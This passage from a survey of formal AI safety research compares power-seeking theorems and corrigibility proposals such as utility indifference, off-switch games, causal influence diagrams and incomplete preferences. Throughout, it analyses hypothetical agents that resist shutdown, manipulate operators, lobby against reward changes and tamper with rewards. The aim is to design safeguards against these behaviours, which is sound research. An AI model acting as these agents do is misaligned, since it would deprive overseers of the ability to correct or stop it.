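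Retargetability is the general version of this property. Call any input to a decision procedure a setting. A procedure is *n*-retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if there are *n* rearrangements that each turn every setting favouring A into one favouring B. The rearrangements must also stay within the settings under consideration and never produce the same setting twice. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit,

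(number of settings favouring B) ≥ *n* × (number of settings favouring A)

In the table, *n* is 2, so the inequality is 4 ≥ 2 × 2. The 2021 definition of "most" is the special case *n* = 1, which here gives the weaker inequality 4 ≥ 2.

This definition also applies to procedures that aren't optimal, and even to ones that don't use rewards. It covers a learner that tries actions, sometimes at random, estimates the reward from each, and then settles on the best. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has five opening moves, such a learner is 4-retargetable from "down" to the other four moves.

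Some procedures fall outside the definition, such as a player who chooses death whatever the setting. A learning algorithm can also fall outside it by being too weak. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards can't redirect it to another room. Go-Explore, a later method that explores far better, probably can be redirected. The paper speculates that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, but the argument about these two algorithms is informal.

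### What a random chooser seeks

A player that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random also counts as retargetable. It survives with probability 2/3 in every setting, so no setting makes death more likely than survival, and the condition holds trivially. By the theorem, this player also "tends to seek power".

In the paper, a policy seeks power if its actions lead to states from which an agent could do well by many different reward functions. This definition describes where the policy goes but not why, and the reason matters once gaining power reduces utility. Suppose going right subtracts 6 points of utility. A player who maximizes utility now survives in only two of the six rows, because a cherry or an apple worth 10 nets 4, which is less than a death worth 5. The random player still survives two times out of three, because it doesn't respond to what survival is worth. Most worries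 about AI systems seeking power concern agents that would respond as the maximizer does, by accepting losses or working around obstacles.

With the added generality, it also matters whether rewards are attached to actions or to outcomes. Suppose every opening move in *Montezuma's Revenge* except "down" is fatal. A procedure that chooses by the reward attached to each move will usually die, because four of the five moves are fatal. A procedure that chooses by the reward attached to where it ends up will usually pick "down" and live. Turner and Tadepalli reasonably regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and less useful in practice, but the theorem covers both kinds and doesn't by itself establish which one a trained system has.

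### From rewards to learned goals

In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge the gap between the reward used in training and the goal a trained agent pursues, which Levine also warns about. Turner draws a bolder conclusion in a doctoral thesis from the same year, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), saying the theorems suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction" because most agent goals conflict with human ones. That inference still needs a premise about which goals training produces.

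The best attempt to supply one is Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). In the video game CoinRun, the coin always lay at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to reach the end behaved just like one that learned to get the coin. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training. They assume the agent learns one goal from this set at random, with every goal equally likely.

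Suppose the agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can reach only states it never visited in training. Training put no constraint on the rewards of those states, so shuffling them produces another reward function in the set. Krakovna and Kramar can therefore apply the retargetability theorem, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting. In their model, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, so the swap makes carrying on better if the discounted number of visits to the other state is above 1.

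With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent enters on the next step and never leaves counts for 10 visits. If the agent needs 30 steps to get there, the state counts for about 0.47 visits and doesn't qualify. With γ = 0.99, a state 30 steps away counts for about 75 visits. If *n* states qualify, then, ignoring ties, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with three such states the share is at least three quarters.

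Unlike the 2021 theorems, Krakovna and Kramar's theorem excludes goals that training would have ruled out. It still assumes a finite MDP and an agent that pursues its goal optimally, and it also assumes that rewards are nonnegative, the discount factor is high and the agent cannot return to familiar states. The least plausible assumption is that all compatible goals are equally likely. This treats the rewards of unfamiliar states as if training had no influence on them, whereas an agent that learned to stop on request in one building would probably carry some of that behavior over to another. Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for research on how likely they are to hold.

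### Power without a stream of rewards

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that the earlier theorems assume too much about goals and environments. In particular, most concern agents that collect a discounted reward at every step. Tarsney instead uses finite decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes, and allows any utility function over those outcomes. The agent must still maximize expected utility.

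Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random. The distribution must stay the same when utilities are shuffled among outcomes, give every range of utility functions a nonzero probability, and almost never produce an agent that values all outcomes equally. A result counts only if it holds for every such distribution.

An agent has more power, on this view, if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Tarsney compares two situations, X and Y, in four ways:

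| X gives more power than Y if | An agent with random goals is |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | more likely to choose X |
| X extends Y's lotteries in every direction | certain to choose X |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and more | at least as likely to choose X |
| X extends a relabelled copy in every direction | more likely to choose X |

Suppose Y gives you coffee and X lets you choose coffee or tea. If you prefer tea, you pick X. If you prefer coffee, X and Y are equally good and you toss a coin. An agent that is equally likely to prefer either drink therefore chooses X 75% of the time. The choice becomes certain if Y instead gives you coffee, tea or water with equal probability, while X lets you raise the chance of any one of them to a half. Anyone who cares which drink they get will then choose X.

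When X contains a relabelled copy of Y, an extra option doesn't always make X more likely to be chosen. Suppose Y gives a 1/2 chance of coffee, 1/3 of tea and 1/6 of water. X offers a choice between two lotteries, one with a 1/3 chance of coffee and 1/2 of tea, the other with 1/6 and 2/3, and both with a 1/6 chance of water. The first lottery is Y with coffee and tea swapped, and the second is an extra option. Coffee lovers choose Y and tea lovers choose X, so the odds are even.

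Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In the first situation, it can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which situation a random agent is more likely to choose depends on whether agents are easy or hard to please, and ignorance about their goals leaves that open. Turner and colleagues had already noticed that POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. Tarsney shows that no definition of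 power can avoid this kind of dependence and still predict every choice.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation can be better for an expected utility maximizer, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney's theory therefore predicts most about an agent with a realistic chance of dominating everyone else, and much less about one among many roughly equal competitors, for whom seeking power requires sacrifices and carries risk.

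Tarsney's theory and Turner and Tadepalli's theory generalize the 2021 work in different directions, and neither contains the other. Tarsney's theory doesn't cover the random Pac-Man player or a learner that hasn't yet found the best action, because neither maximizes expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli's theory also covers decisions based on the expected utility of outcomes, so the two theories overlap on relabelled copies. But counting settings within an orbit doesn't yield Tarsney's result about certainty or the proof that no complete ranking exists.

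### Does useful mean pursued?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims that Bostrom combines: that power or resources would be useful to most agents, and that it would be rational for most agents to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow adds that some definitions make the usefulness of power trivial. If power is the ability to achieve your ends without sacrificing anything, it is useful in the same trivial sense as free birthday candles. Tarsney replies that even simple theorems about power have consequences for behaviour, because an agent that is certain to prefer a more powerful position will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

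Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. How much Sia values one possible world is independent of how much it values any other. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In larger problems, Gallow finds three biases: towards leaving less to chance, keeping current desires, and allowing more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

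Even odds between any two plans can still produce a strong overall tendency. Suppose Sia has ten equally promising plans, and nine of them begin with building better tools. Each plan is as likely to be better than any other as to be worse, but the best plan begins with tools nine times out of ten. Gallow's third bias allows for this, so the remaining dispute is over how often resources open up more plans than they close. Resources can also leave more to chance, and when a reader raised a case in which these two biases conflict, Gallow had no idea which would be stronger. Gallow accepts that critics can reasonably question how the model spreads probability over desires, since people and AI systems probably value similar worlds similarly, but asks which distribution they would use instead.

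Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney assumes that a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as a dead one, so survival offers everything death does and usually more. That doesn't follow if an agent can value "alive but idle" differently from "dead". *The Veto Variable* avoids random goals and argues that any goal that takes time to achieve suffers if someone might cancel it first, but it concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic issue that these arguments need an account of what it is to promote a goal. The theorems mostly assume that whatever raises the expected value an agent can attain counts as promoting its goal.

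Thorstad's criticism is mainly about what people infer from the theorems. Showing that AI threatens humanity would require showing that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering people, but the theorems show at most that agents have some reason to keep their options open. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad is right about this gap, and one of Tarsney's examples illustrates it. If everyone ordering a pizza would defer to anyone else's suggestion, each person has absolute power over the toppings, but nobody has disempowered anyone. Tarsney replies that the theorems were only one premise of the larger argument, and that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent being power-seeking would be alarming. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't supply the missing premises.

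Thorstad also objects that the formal models describe agents that are clever enough to defeat humanity but don't understand why they shouldn't. Language models do understand such reasons. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. Turner's thesis answers this kind of argument by distinguishing knowing what people want from doing it. A model's answer in a conversation is good evidence of what it knows but weaker evidence of what it would do. Thorstad accepts the distinction but wants an argument that advanced agents would lack the motivation to act on what they know, which the theorems don't provide.

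Thorstad's most damaging objection to the counting method is a thought experiment in which "Dreamland" replaces the single shutdown state. Dreamland is a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the 2021 theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either adding Dreamland makes agents safe, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

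The trick surely wouldn't work, so anyone who counts states has to say which differences between them the agent cares about. But this objection doesn't apply to Tarsney's results that don't use relabelling, because their proofs never move utilities between outcomes. If an option lets an agent do everything it could do otherwise, and more, the agent has no reason to refuse it, however we define the states. As Tarsney acknowledges, though, these results rarely apply to real choices, since most actions close off some possibilities.

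### The six tests

The step from Turner and colleagues to Turner and Tadepalli passes all three tests for a generalization. The older result follows from the new one, because choosing an optimal policy in an MDP with the right symmetries is a 1-retargetable procedure. The new theorem also reaches further. Turner and colleagues asked in 2021 whether an environment with a million such symmetries gives agents a stronger tendency to seek power than an environment with one, and the factor *n* in the new theorem implies that it does if the symmetries supply distinct rearrangements. Finally, the relation is asymmetric, because a statement about a half-trained learner cannot be translated into the language of optimal policies.

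The same step barely passes the exclusion test. The theorem rules out a retargetable procedure favouring the smaller set of outcomes in most settings of an orbit, but no single agent's behaviour could contradict it. The step fails the correction test because the 2021 theorems still hold under their original conditions. The most important correction in this line of work, about power and detours, came from readers of an early version.

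Later work has made good use of the theory. Krakovna and Kramar needed the retargetability theorem for their proof. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) built on the MDP approach to shutdown to study how easily an agent that doesn't resist shutdown might start resisting it. According to *The Veto Variable*, the company Gladstone AI also built software that measures POWER in simulated environments.

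The other steps are not generalizations in this sense. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is an application, since the retargetability theorem doesn't follow from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's results about cheap lunches don't follow from any of the later theorems, so their model remains a local formalism. Tarsney's theory doesn't recover the 2021 theorems, because a finite tree can't contain an infinite sequence of rewards. But it does better than the others on exclusion, since it rules out any ranking of all situations by power that uses no information about the agent's goals.

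## Corrigibility proposals compared in one causal model

The power-seeking theorems give some reason to expect that a capable agent would resist shutdown. Corrigibility researchers look for designs that would remove the motive. They began with a separate formalism for each mechanism and later tried to express all the mechanisms in one graphical language. Whether this counts as consolidation depends on what new results anyone can prove in the common language.

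### What a corrigible agent should do

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gave four informal criteria for a corrigible agent. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents.

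For the special case of a shutdown button, they turned these criteria into five requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must have no incentive to prevent a press, and must have no incentive to cause one. Any agents it builds must obey the button too. If nobody presses the button, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never has a motive to deceive or to interfere with the shutdown button. They rejected penalizing these behaviors because an agent that still had the motive would search for methods that the penalty's definition misses.

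### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for doing its normal work and 4 for shutting down after its owner presses the button, and there is an even chance that the owner will press it. If the robot doesn't try to influence the owner, it gets 7 points on average. If it can talk the owner out of pressing the button by losing 1 point, it gets 9, so it will do that. Raising the reward for shutdown to 16 creates the opposite problem, because the robot would then gain by provoking the owner into pressing the button.

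Utility indifference solves this by adjusting the payment to the robot's own choices. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, which varies a technique of Stuart Armstrong's, a robot that takes a first action *a* and then sees the owner press the button receives its shutdown utility plus a correction:

f(*a*) = E[normal utility | no press, *a*] − E[shutdown utility | press, *a*]

If the robot gets 4 points for shutting down and leaves the owner alone, the correction is 10 − 4 = 6, so it expects 10 points whether or not the owner presses the button. Persuading the owner would leave it with 9 points in either case. The paper proves that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not accept any loss, however small, to change the probability of a press.

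The correction also removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the robot is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery stop on command would lower the robot's normal utility from 10 to 9.9. Without that feature, pressing the button would leave the machinery running, which lowers the robot's shutdown utility from 4 to −1,000. The correction makes up the whole loss, so the robot compares 9.9 with 10 and leaves the feature out. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, lists making an AI want to preserve the switch among the aims of this research, but the 2015 formula does not achieve it.

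The formula also gives the robot an incentive to have the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the robot gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the robot could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the robot 10 after tails as well. The robot therefore builds the arm, because it can expect 10 instead of 5. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to destructive acts after bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

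*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes Laurent Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility (2016) as a variant for agents that act over many steps. Without it, a robot that learns from experience might come to avoid the kitchen because people often stop it there. But a safely interruptible agent plans as though nobody will interrupt it, so it has no reason to maintain the means of interruption.

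Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, fixes the problems with the machinery and the coin. The agent imagines one world in which something forces the button to stay unpressed and another in which something presses it. It scores a plan by adding its normal utility in the unpressed world to its shutdown utility in the pressed one. Nothing the agent does can change which world it is in, so it gains nothing by influencing the owner's decision. Forcing the button to stay unpressed does not affect the coin, so the arm is useless. The machinery scores 9.9 + 4 = 13.9 points with the stop feature and 10 − 1,000 = −990 without it, so the agent includes the feature.

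Causal indifference still gives the agent no reason to keep its overseer properly informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which an agent earns slightly more by manipulating its operator. Both utility-indifferent and causally indifferent agents manipulate the operator and then obey whatever instruction they get. The operator sometimes fails to request a needed shutdown and loses 0.25 points on average, but would have lost nothing by switching the agent off at the start.

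### Making the agent uncertain

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relies on uncertainty instead of compensation. It is a simple assistance game in which only the human knows the goal, so the robot defers in order to learn from the human's decision. Indifference gives the robot no such reason to seek information.

The robot's deference is easy to lose. In *The Off-Switch Game* the robot acts only once, but *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* considers a robot with 100 rounds and two possible actions. When it proposes one action and the human tells it to shut off, it correctly concludes that this action is worse than doing nothing. But shutting off would give up 99 rounds in which the other action might turn out well, so it stays on and proposes that one. The post repairs the example by letting the human say "wait", which rejects a proposal without ordering a shutdown. It then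 considers the case where answering each question takes the human some effort. A robot that asks before picking up each mug is nearly useless, and one that takes that effort into account will sometimes act without giving the human a chance to stop it.

A more serious failure occurs when the robot misunderstands how people express their values. Soares and colleagues had already described this problem in 2015, using the example of an agent whose task is to maximize everyone's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by voicing dissatisfaction. The agent would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

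Carey and Everitt give a similar numerical example. A person wants one of three options and reports which one. Manipulating the person brings a small gain but distorts the report. An assistance-game agent that thinks it understands the distortion will manipulate the person and then decode the answer. If it is wrong, the person's expected utility is −2/3. An agent that did not manipulate the person and followed the report would achieve 2/3, regardless of how manipulation distorts reports.

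### Drawing agents as graphs

These mechanisms are hard to compare because one adds a term to a utility function, another changes which worlds the agent imagines, and a third gives it something to learn. They can all be drawn as causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it values, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to their effects, and dotted arrows run to a decision from whatever the agent can observe when making it.

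Such a diagram is mainly useful for ruling out motives. An agent can gain by controlling something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to something it values. For example, if an agent's reward function is stored on a computer the agent can reach, a path leads from its actions through the stored function to its later rewards, so it may gain by rewriting the function. Everitt and colleagues also diagram a remedy, in which the agent judges every imagined future by its current reward function. The path disappears because rewriting the function no longer affects the rewards in the agent's plans.

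"Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams" claims that its diagrams can represent the most prominent safety frameworks in a unified way. It draws about a dozen of them, including assistance games, debates between two AI systems, and oracles that predict what would happen if nobody read their answers. It acknowledges that the diagrams barely show imperfect rationality, and that a large collection of separate AI services does not naturally fit a picture built around agents. The paper compares the frameworks by inspecting the diagrams and does not prove a safety property that covers several of them.

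### Shutdown as a causal model

Carey and Everitt took that further step for shutdown. They attach a formula to each node of a diagram, so that anyone can calculate what a policy leads to. Every shutdown problem in their sense contains this chain:

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility

The agent's first decision can influence whether the human requests shutdown, and its second is how to respond. "Shutdown" means the agent and any agents it has created have all stopped, so a robot that turns itself off while its machinery keeps running has not shut down.

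Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users value the conversation, and half would be better off without it. If the conversation continues, it is worth +1 to a user who values it and −1 to one who doesn't. If the chatbot shuts down, the user gets 0. Users ask for what is good for them unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite. The chatbot can then obey the request or invert it. Carey and Everitt compare the policy of respecting the user and obeying with the policy of manipulating and inverting. It helps to add a third policy, which manipulates and then obeys:

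| Policy | User who values the chat | User who doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Asks to continue, chat continues: +1 | Asks to stop, chat stops: 0 | 1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | Asks to stop, chat stops: 0 | Asks to continue, chat continues: −1 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate and invert | Asks to stop, chat continues: +1 | Asks to continue, chat stops: 0 | 1/2 |

Obedience alone does not protect the user, as the middle row shows. Carey and Everitt therefore require three conditions, which they jointly call shutdown instructability:

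- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1. This must hold even in situations where the human would not in fact have made the request.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent carry on has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. The agent has to act in a way that ensures this.
- Caution: the expected utility of shutting the agent down is at least 0, the level that counts as neutral for the human.

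Such an agent does no harm in expectation. If the human observes a situation where carrying on is worse than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets exactly what shutdown provides. In all other situations, carrying on is at least as good as shutdown. Averaged over all situations, the human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and by caution, always shutting down is worth at least 0.

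Caution rules out a kind of harm that vigilance and obedience allow. Suppose an agent makes a city's electricity supply depend on it, so that the city loses 4 points if the agent carries on and 5 if it is shut down. A vigilant operator then has no reason to request shutdown, so an obedient agent carries on and the city loses 4 points.

The policy of manipulating and inverting does as well in the table as respecting and obeying, because it happens to act on the user's real values. Carey and Everitt show its flaw by changing those values so that users care only about whether the chatbot does what they ask. Unlike the respectful chatbot, the inverting one would then fail them every time, which is worse than shutting down at once. More generally, they prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it does at least as well as shutdown after every change in the human's values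 and behaviour that leaves vigilance intact. This result largely settled a conjecture that Alexander Turner and Michael Dennis had discussed informally in 2020.

The common model also shows what the older methods assume. Utility indifference produces an agent that obeys the requests people actually make, provided, among other things, that pursuing its normal goal never destroys its ability to shut down. Causal indifference needs only that some obedient policy exists, because the agent will keep that option open. An assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if, among other conditions, it comes to know the human's values and the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

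Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximizes a reward subject to the three conditions. It is sound almost by definition, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. They acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximize it. The three conditions are therefore more useful as a target for approximate methods than as a procedure to implement directly.

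### What the definition leaves out

Under the 2015 criteria, an agent should not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, which is a condition on its intentions. Shutdown instructability depends only on the agent's behavior and its consequences. Carey and Everitt argue that this makes it easier to test, since nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximizes utility. But an agent that tries and fails to deceive its overseer could satisfy shutdown instructability while violating the 2015 criteria.

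The definition also permits manipulation unrelated to shutdown. In the paper's example, an agent cures cancer but also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would still let it continue because its work does more good than harm. Even the inverting chatbot fails only the obedience condition. Its users count as vigilant because it already stops whenever continuing would harm them, so they never need to ask it to stop.

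An agent that immediately switches itself off also passes, as long as its absence does no harm. The 2015 requirements exclude it for two reasons: it causes its own shutdown, and it does not pursue its normal goal. Soares and colleagues also wanted agents to accept changes to their goals, whereas Carey and Everitt model a single yes-or-no shutdown request. They expect this restricted problem to be key to solving the general one, which is plausible but unproven.

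### One diagram for a safe agent and an unsafe one

The best evidence against the common language comes from an attempt to use it. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) applied an indifference method to an agent whose reward function people can replace through an input terminal. In a simulation, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. At first, a petrol car is worth 2 points and an electric car 1. After the agent's sixth step, people change the value of a petrol car to −2. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use its remaining resources to lobby for a delay to the change.

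An ordinary agent lobbies against a change to its reward function, and if its lobbying is effective enough, the change never happens. Holtman's safer agent never lobbies in this simulation. When its reward function changes, it receives a balancing reward equal to what it could have earned under the old function minus what it can earn under the new one. With 19 steps left and no discounting, that is 380 − 190 = 190 points.

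Holtman then drew the safer agent as a causal influence diagram and found that the same diagram fitted the ordinary agent exactly. Both agents' rewards depend on the terminal's signal and the state of the world, so both diagrams need the same arrows. The balancing term changes only the formula that combines these causes. Carey and Everitt likewise use one diagram for utility indifference and causal indifference. One kind of agent imagines that nobody will request shutdown and the other imagines that somebody might, but this difference appears only in the probabilities.

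Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, solved the problem with two diagrams. A learning-world diagram shows the agent's real surroundings, including the terminal. A planning-world diagram shows the imaginary world in which the agent works out its best action, which it then carries out in the real one. Holtman redraws the arrows in the planning world so that every future reward depends on the agent's current reward function.

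Suppose the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new reward function that gives it 10^10000 points at the next step. If it plans with an accurate diagram of the terminal, it types in the new function. In the redrawn planning world, the new function never affects any reward, so the agent gains nothing by typing it in and makes paperclips. The redrawn diagram shows this safety property because no path leads from the agent's decisions through the terminal's later signals to the agent's rewards.

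The new agent makes exactly the same decisions as the 2020 agent, whose construction Holtman calls "more opaque". By the asymmetry test, the second design is therefore a renaming, but a useful one, because readers can see in the diagram what previously took dense proofs. The design is also close to the remedy Everitt and colleagues drew in 2019, in which the agent plans with its current reward function. The earlier problem came from using a single diagram of the real world. Causal diagrams can express indifference if they also show the world in which the agent plans.

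Redrawing the agent does not remove its other faults. The terminal's signal no longer matters to the agent, but an agent that makes paperclips might still dismantle the terminal for scrap metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and supplying cheaper scrap nearby. In another of Holtman's simulations, people who find that the terminal has no effect attack the factory's petrol equipment. The balancing payment depends on an imagined future in which this happens, so it is too small, and the supposedly safe agent lobbies at moderate levels of lobbying power. The agent also plans as though its goal will never change. In one run, just before the change, it stopped production to build petrol-car machinery that it never used.

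A diagram thus does not determine how an agent behaves, and agents that behave identically can have different diagrams. Diagrams also leave out quantities. Carey (2024) acknowledges in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that the methods for reading incentives off a graph can address whether an incentive is present but not how strong it is. An arrow looks the same whether an agent would gain a thousandth of a point or a thousand points by deceiving its overseer. Carey and Everitt went beyond a shared notation by using it to state a property and prove conditions under which the older proposals have that property.

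### How the causal model does on the six tests

The 2019 diagrams translate earlier proposals, and only the 2023 theory might generalize them. It recovers only some of the earlier results. Carey and Everitt reproduce the known failures of the older methods, but one of their proofs relies on a theorem about utility indifference from the 2015 paper. They also don't fully recover the main theorem of the off-switch game, because their result for assistance games assumes that the agent ends up knowing the human's values, whereas the robot in the original game needs to learn only whether its action is good or bad.

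The theory clearly passes the test of reach. It covers any human behaviour, agents that build other agents, and requests that stop the machine directly, and it largely settled Turner and Dennis's conjecture. The result of the asymmetry test differs between the formal and informal parts of the older work. The formal model of 2015 has no utility function for the human, so it cannot express that an agent is harmless. But the new theory cannot express the informal criterion about attempted manipulation. It therefore extends the earlier models of shutdown but is not a general theory of corrigibility.

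The theory also passes the exclusion test. Its theorem rules out expected harm from an obedient and cautious agent with a vigilant overseer, so a single policy that met these conditions and did harm in expectation would refute it. The theory also corrects the indifference methods by stating an assumption they need to be safe, which is that an agent with no interest in the human's request will still leave the human informed enough to make the right request. The example of the manipulated operator shows that this assumption can be false.

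There is less evidence of practical use. According to Carey, researchers have used the underlying causal models to analyse deception and unfairness, and a group including Carey and Everitt used them to reduce how much a simulated recommender system changed its users' preferences. Carey wrote in 2024 that the shutdown theory had no demonstrated impact yet, and that only a handful of projects had tried incentive concepts in practical experiments. One likely reason is that most leading AI systems do not use causal models, and any causal knowledge they have is spread across their weights, where designers cannot easily read or change it.

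## Newer theories of corrigibility and their conflicting assumptions

Carey and Everitt describe how a corrigible agent behaves, but not what it should want. Four newer proposals suggest different answers: incomplete preferences, five ranked objectives, a rewritten version of almost any goal, and corrigibility as the only goal. Two other theories keep the helpful robot of the off-switch game but change what the human knows or how many robots there are.

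### Preferences about the shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) imagines an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. If trying has no downside, an expected utility maximizer with a preference about whether it shuts down will try to prevent or cause a press, much as the earlier robot talked its owner out of pressing the button.

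Thornley proves that the same thing happens to a wider class of agents than expected utility maximizers. Such an agent has transitive preferences, and its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available. It predicts at least one step ahead and prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between options it is indifferent between. Finally, it neither likes nor dislikes trying to manipulate the button for its own sake. If an agent like this prefers continuing to run over shutting down, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed. If it prefers shutting down, it will try to cause the button to be pressed.

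Thornley's second theorem shows why it is hard to solve this problem by giving an agent no preference about shutdown. The difficulty arises if the agent's preferences are complete, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it could discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. If it always prefers discovering more facts when the length of life is the same, it can be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 comparisons between a short life and a long one.

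The third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to prevent shutdown. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today will give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. A more patient agent will give up more, but patience also helps make an agent useful.

Developers could try training the agent to dislike manipulating the button, which would violate the first theorem's last condition. Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. An agent trained not to block the button might learn to avoid only the methods it encountered in training, and later build a decoy button or mislead its owner. Even a general dislike might be too weak to stop the agent when it finds an unusually good opportunity.

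Thornley proposes giving up completeness instead. Someone who can't decide between becoming a judge and becoming a cellist may still be undecided after learning that judges earn slightly more. Similarly, the agent would have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, no matter how much one of them improved.

For example, suppose a robot will clean 3 rooms if it shuts down tonight and 6 if it shuts down tomorrow night. If it cooperates, the probability of shutdown tonight is 0.9. Resisting lowers this to 0.1 but takes time, so the robot cleans one room fewer in either case. An expected utility maximizer resists, because it expects to clean 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7 rooms if it resists and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3 if it cooperates. A robot with no preference between shutdown times compares the two options separately for each time. It cooperates, because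 it then cleans 3 rooms instead of 2 if it shuts down tonight, and 6 instead of 5 if it shuts down tomorrow night.

This works only if resistance has some downside for the robot, as it usually does. It also makes the robot reckless. If rushing would let it clean 4 rooms today instead of 3, but would almost certainly lead its owner to switch it off tonight, the robot rushes, because it ignores how its actions affect how long it keeps running. The owner can at least switch it off and retrain it. Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the agent also treats even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown command as guaranteed. It might therefore spend its last minutes preparing for a future it will almost certainly not have.

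### Five objectives in one reward

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) attributes failures of corrigibility to the reward rather than to the completeness of preferences. Nayebi's "no-go" theorem concerns environments where one action shuts the agent down, after which it receives no reward, and another tampers with the reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one. These environments also contain catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores as positive. According to the theorem, no single scalar reward (one number per step), maximized as a discounted sum, can make an agent meet all five requirements of 2015 in every such environment. An agent that maximizes one will tamper, because tampering yields the most reward.

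Nayebi's remedy is to give the agent five objectives, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch accessible, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects, and do the task. The agent multiplies its score on each objective by a weight and adds up the results. The weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any side effect scores −1. A robot that waits, tells the truth and causes no side effects gets 7 + 4 = 11, plus or minus up to 1 for the task. One that acts without approval gets at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting scores higher whatever the task.

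Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent with suitable weights always waits and tells the truth, however irrational the human is. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If acting is worth −2 to the human, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible agent still does harm. To show that the agent is beneficial, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution and applies their theorem.

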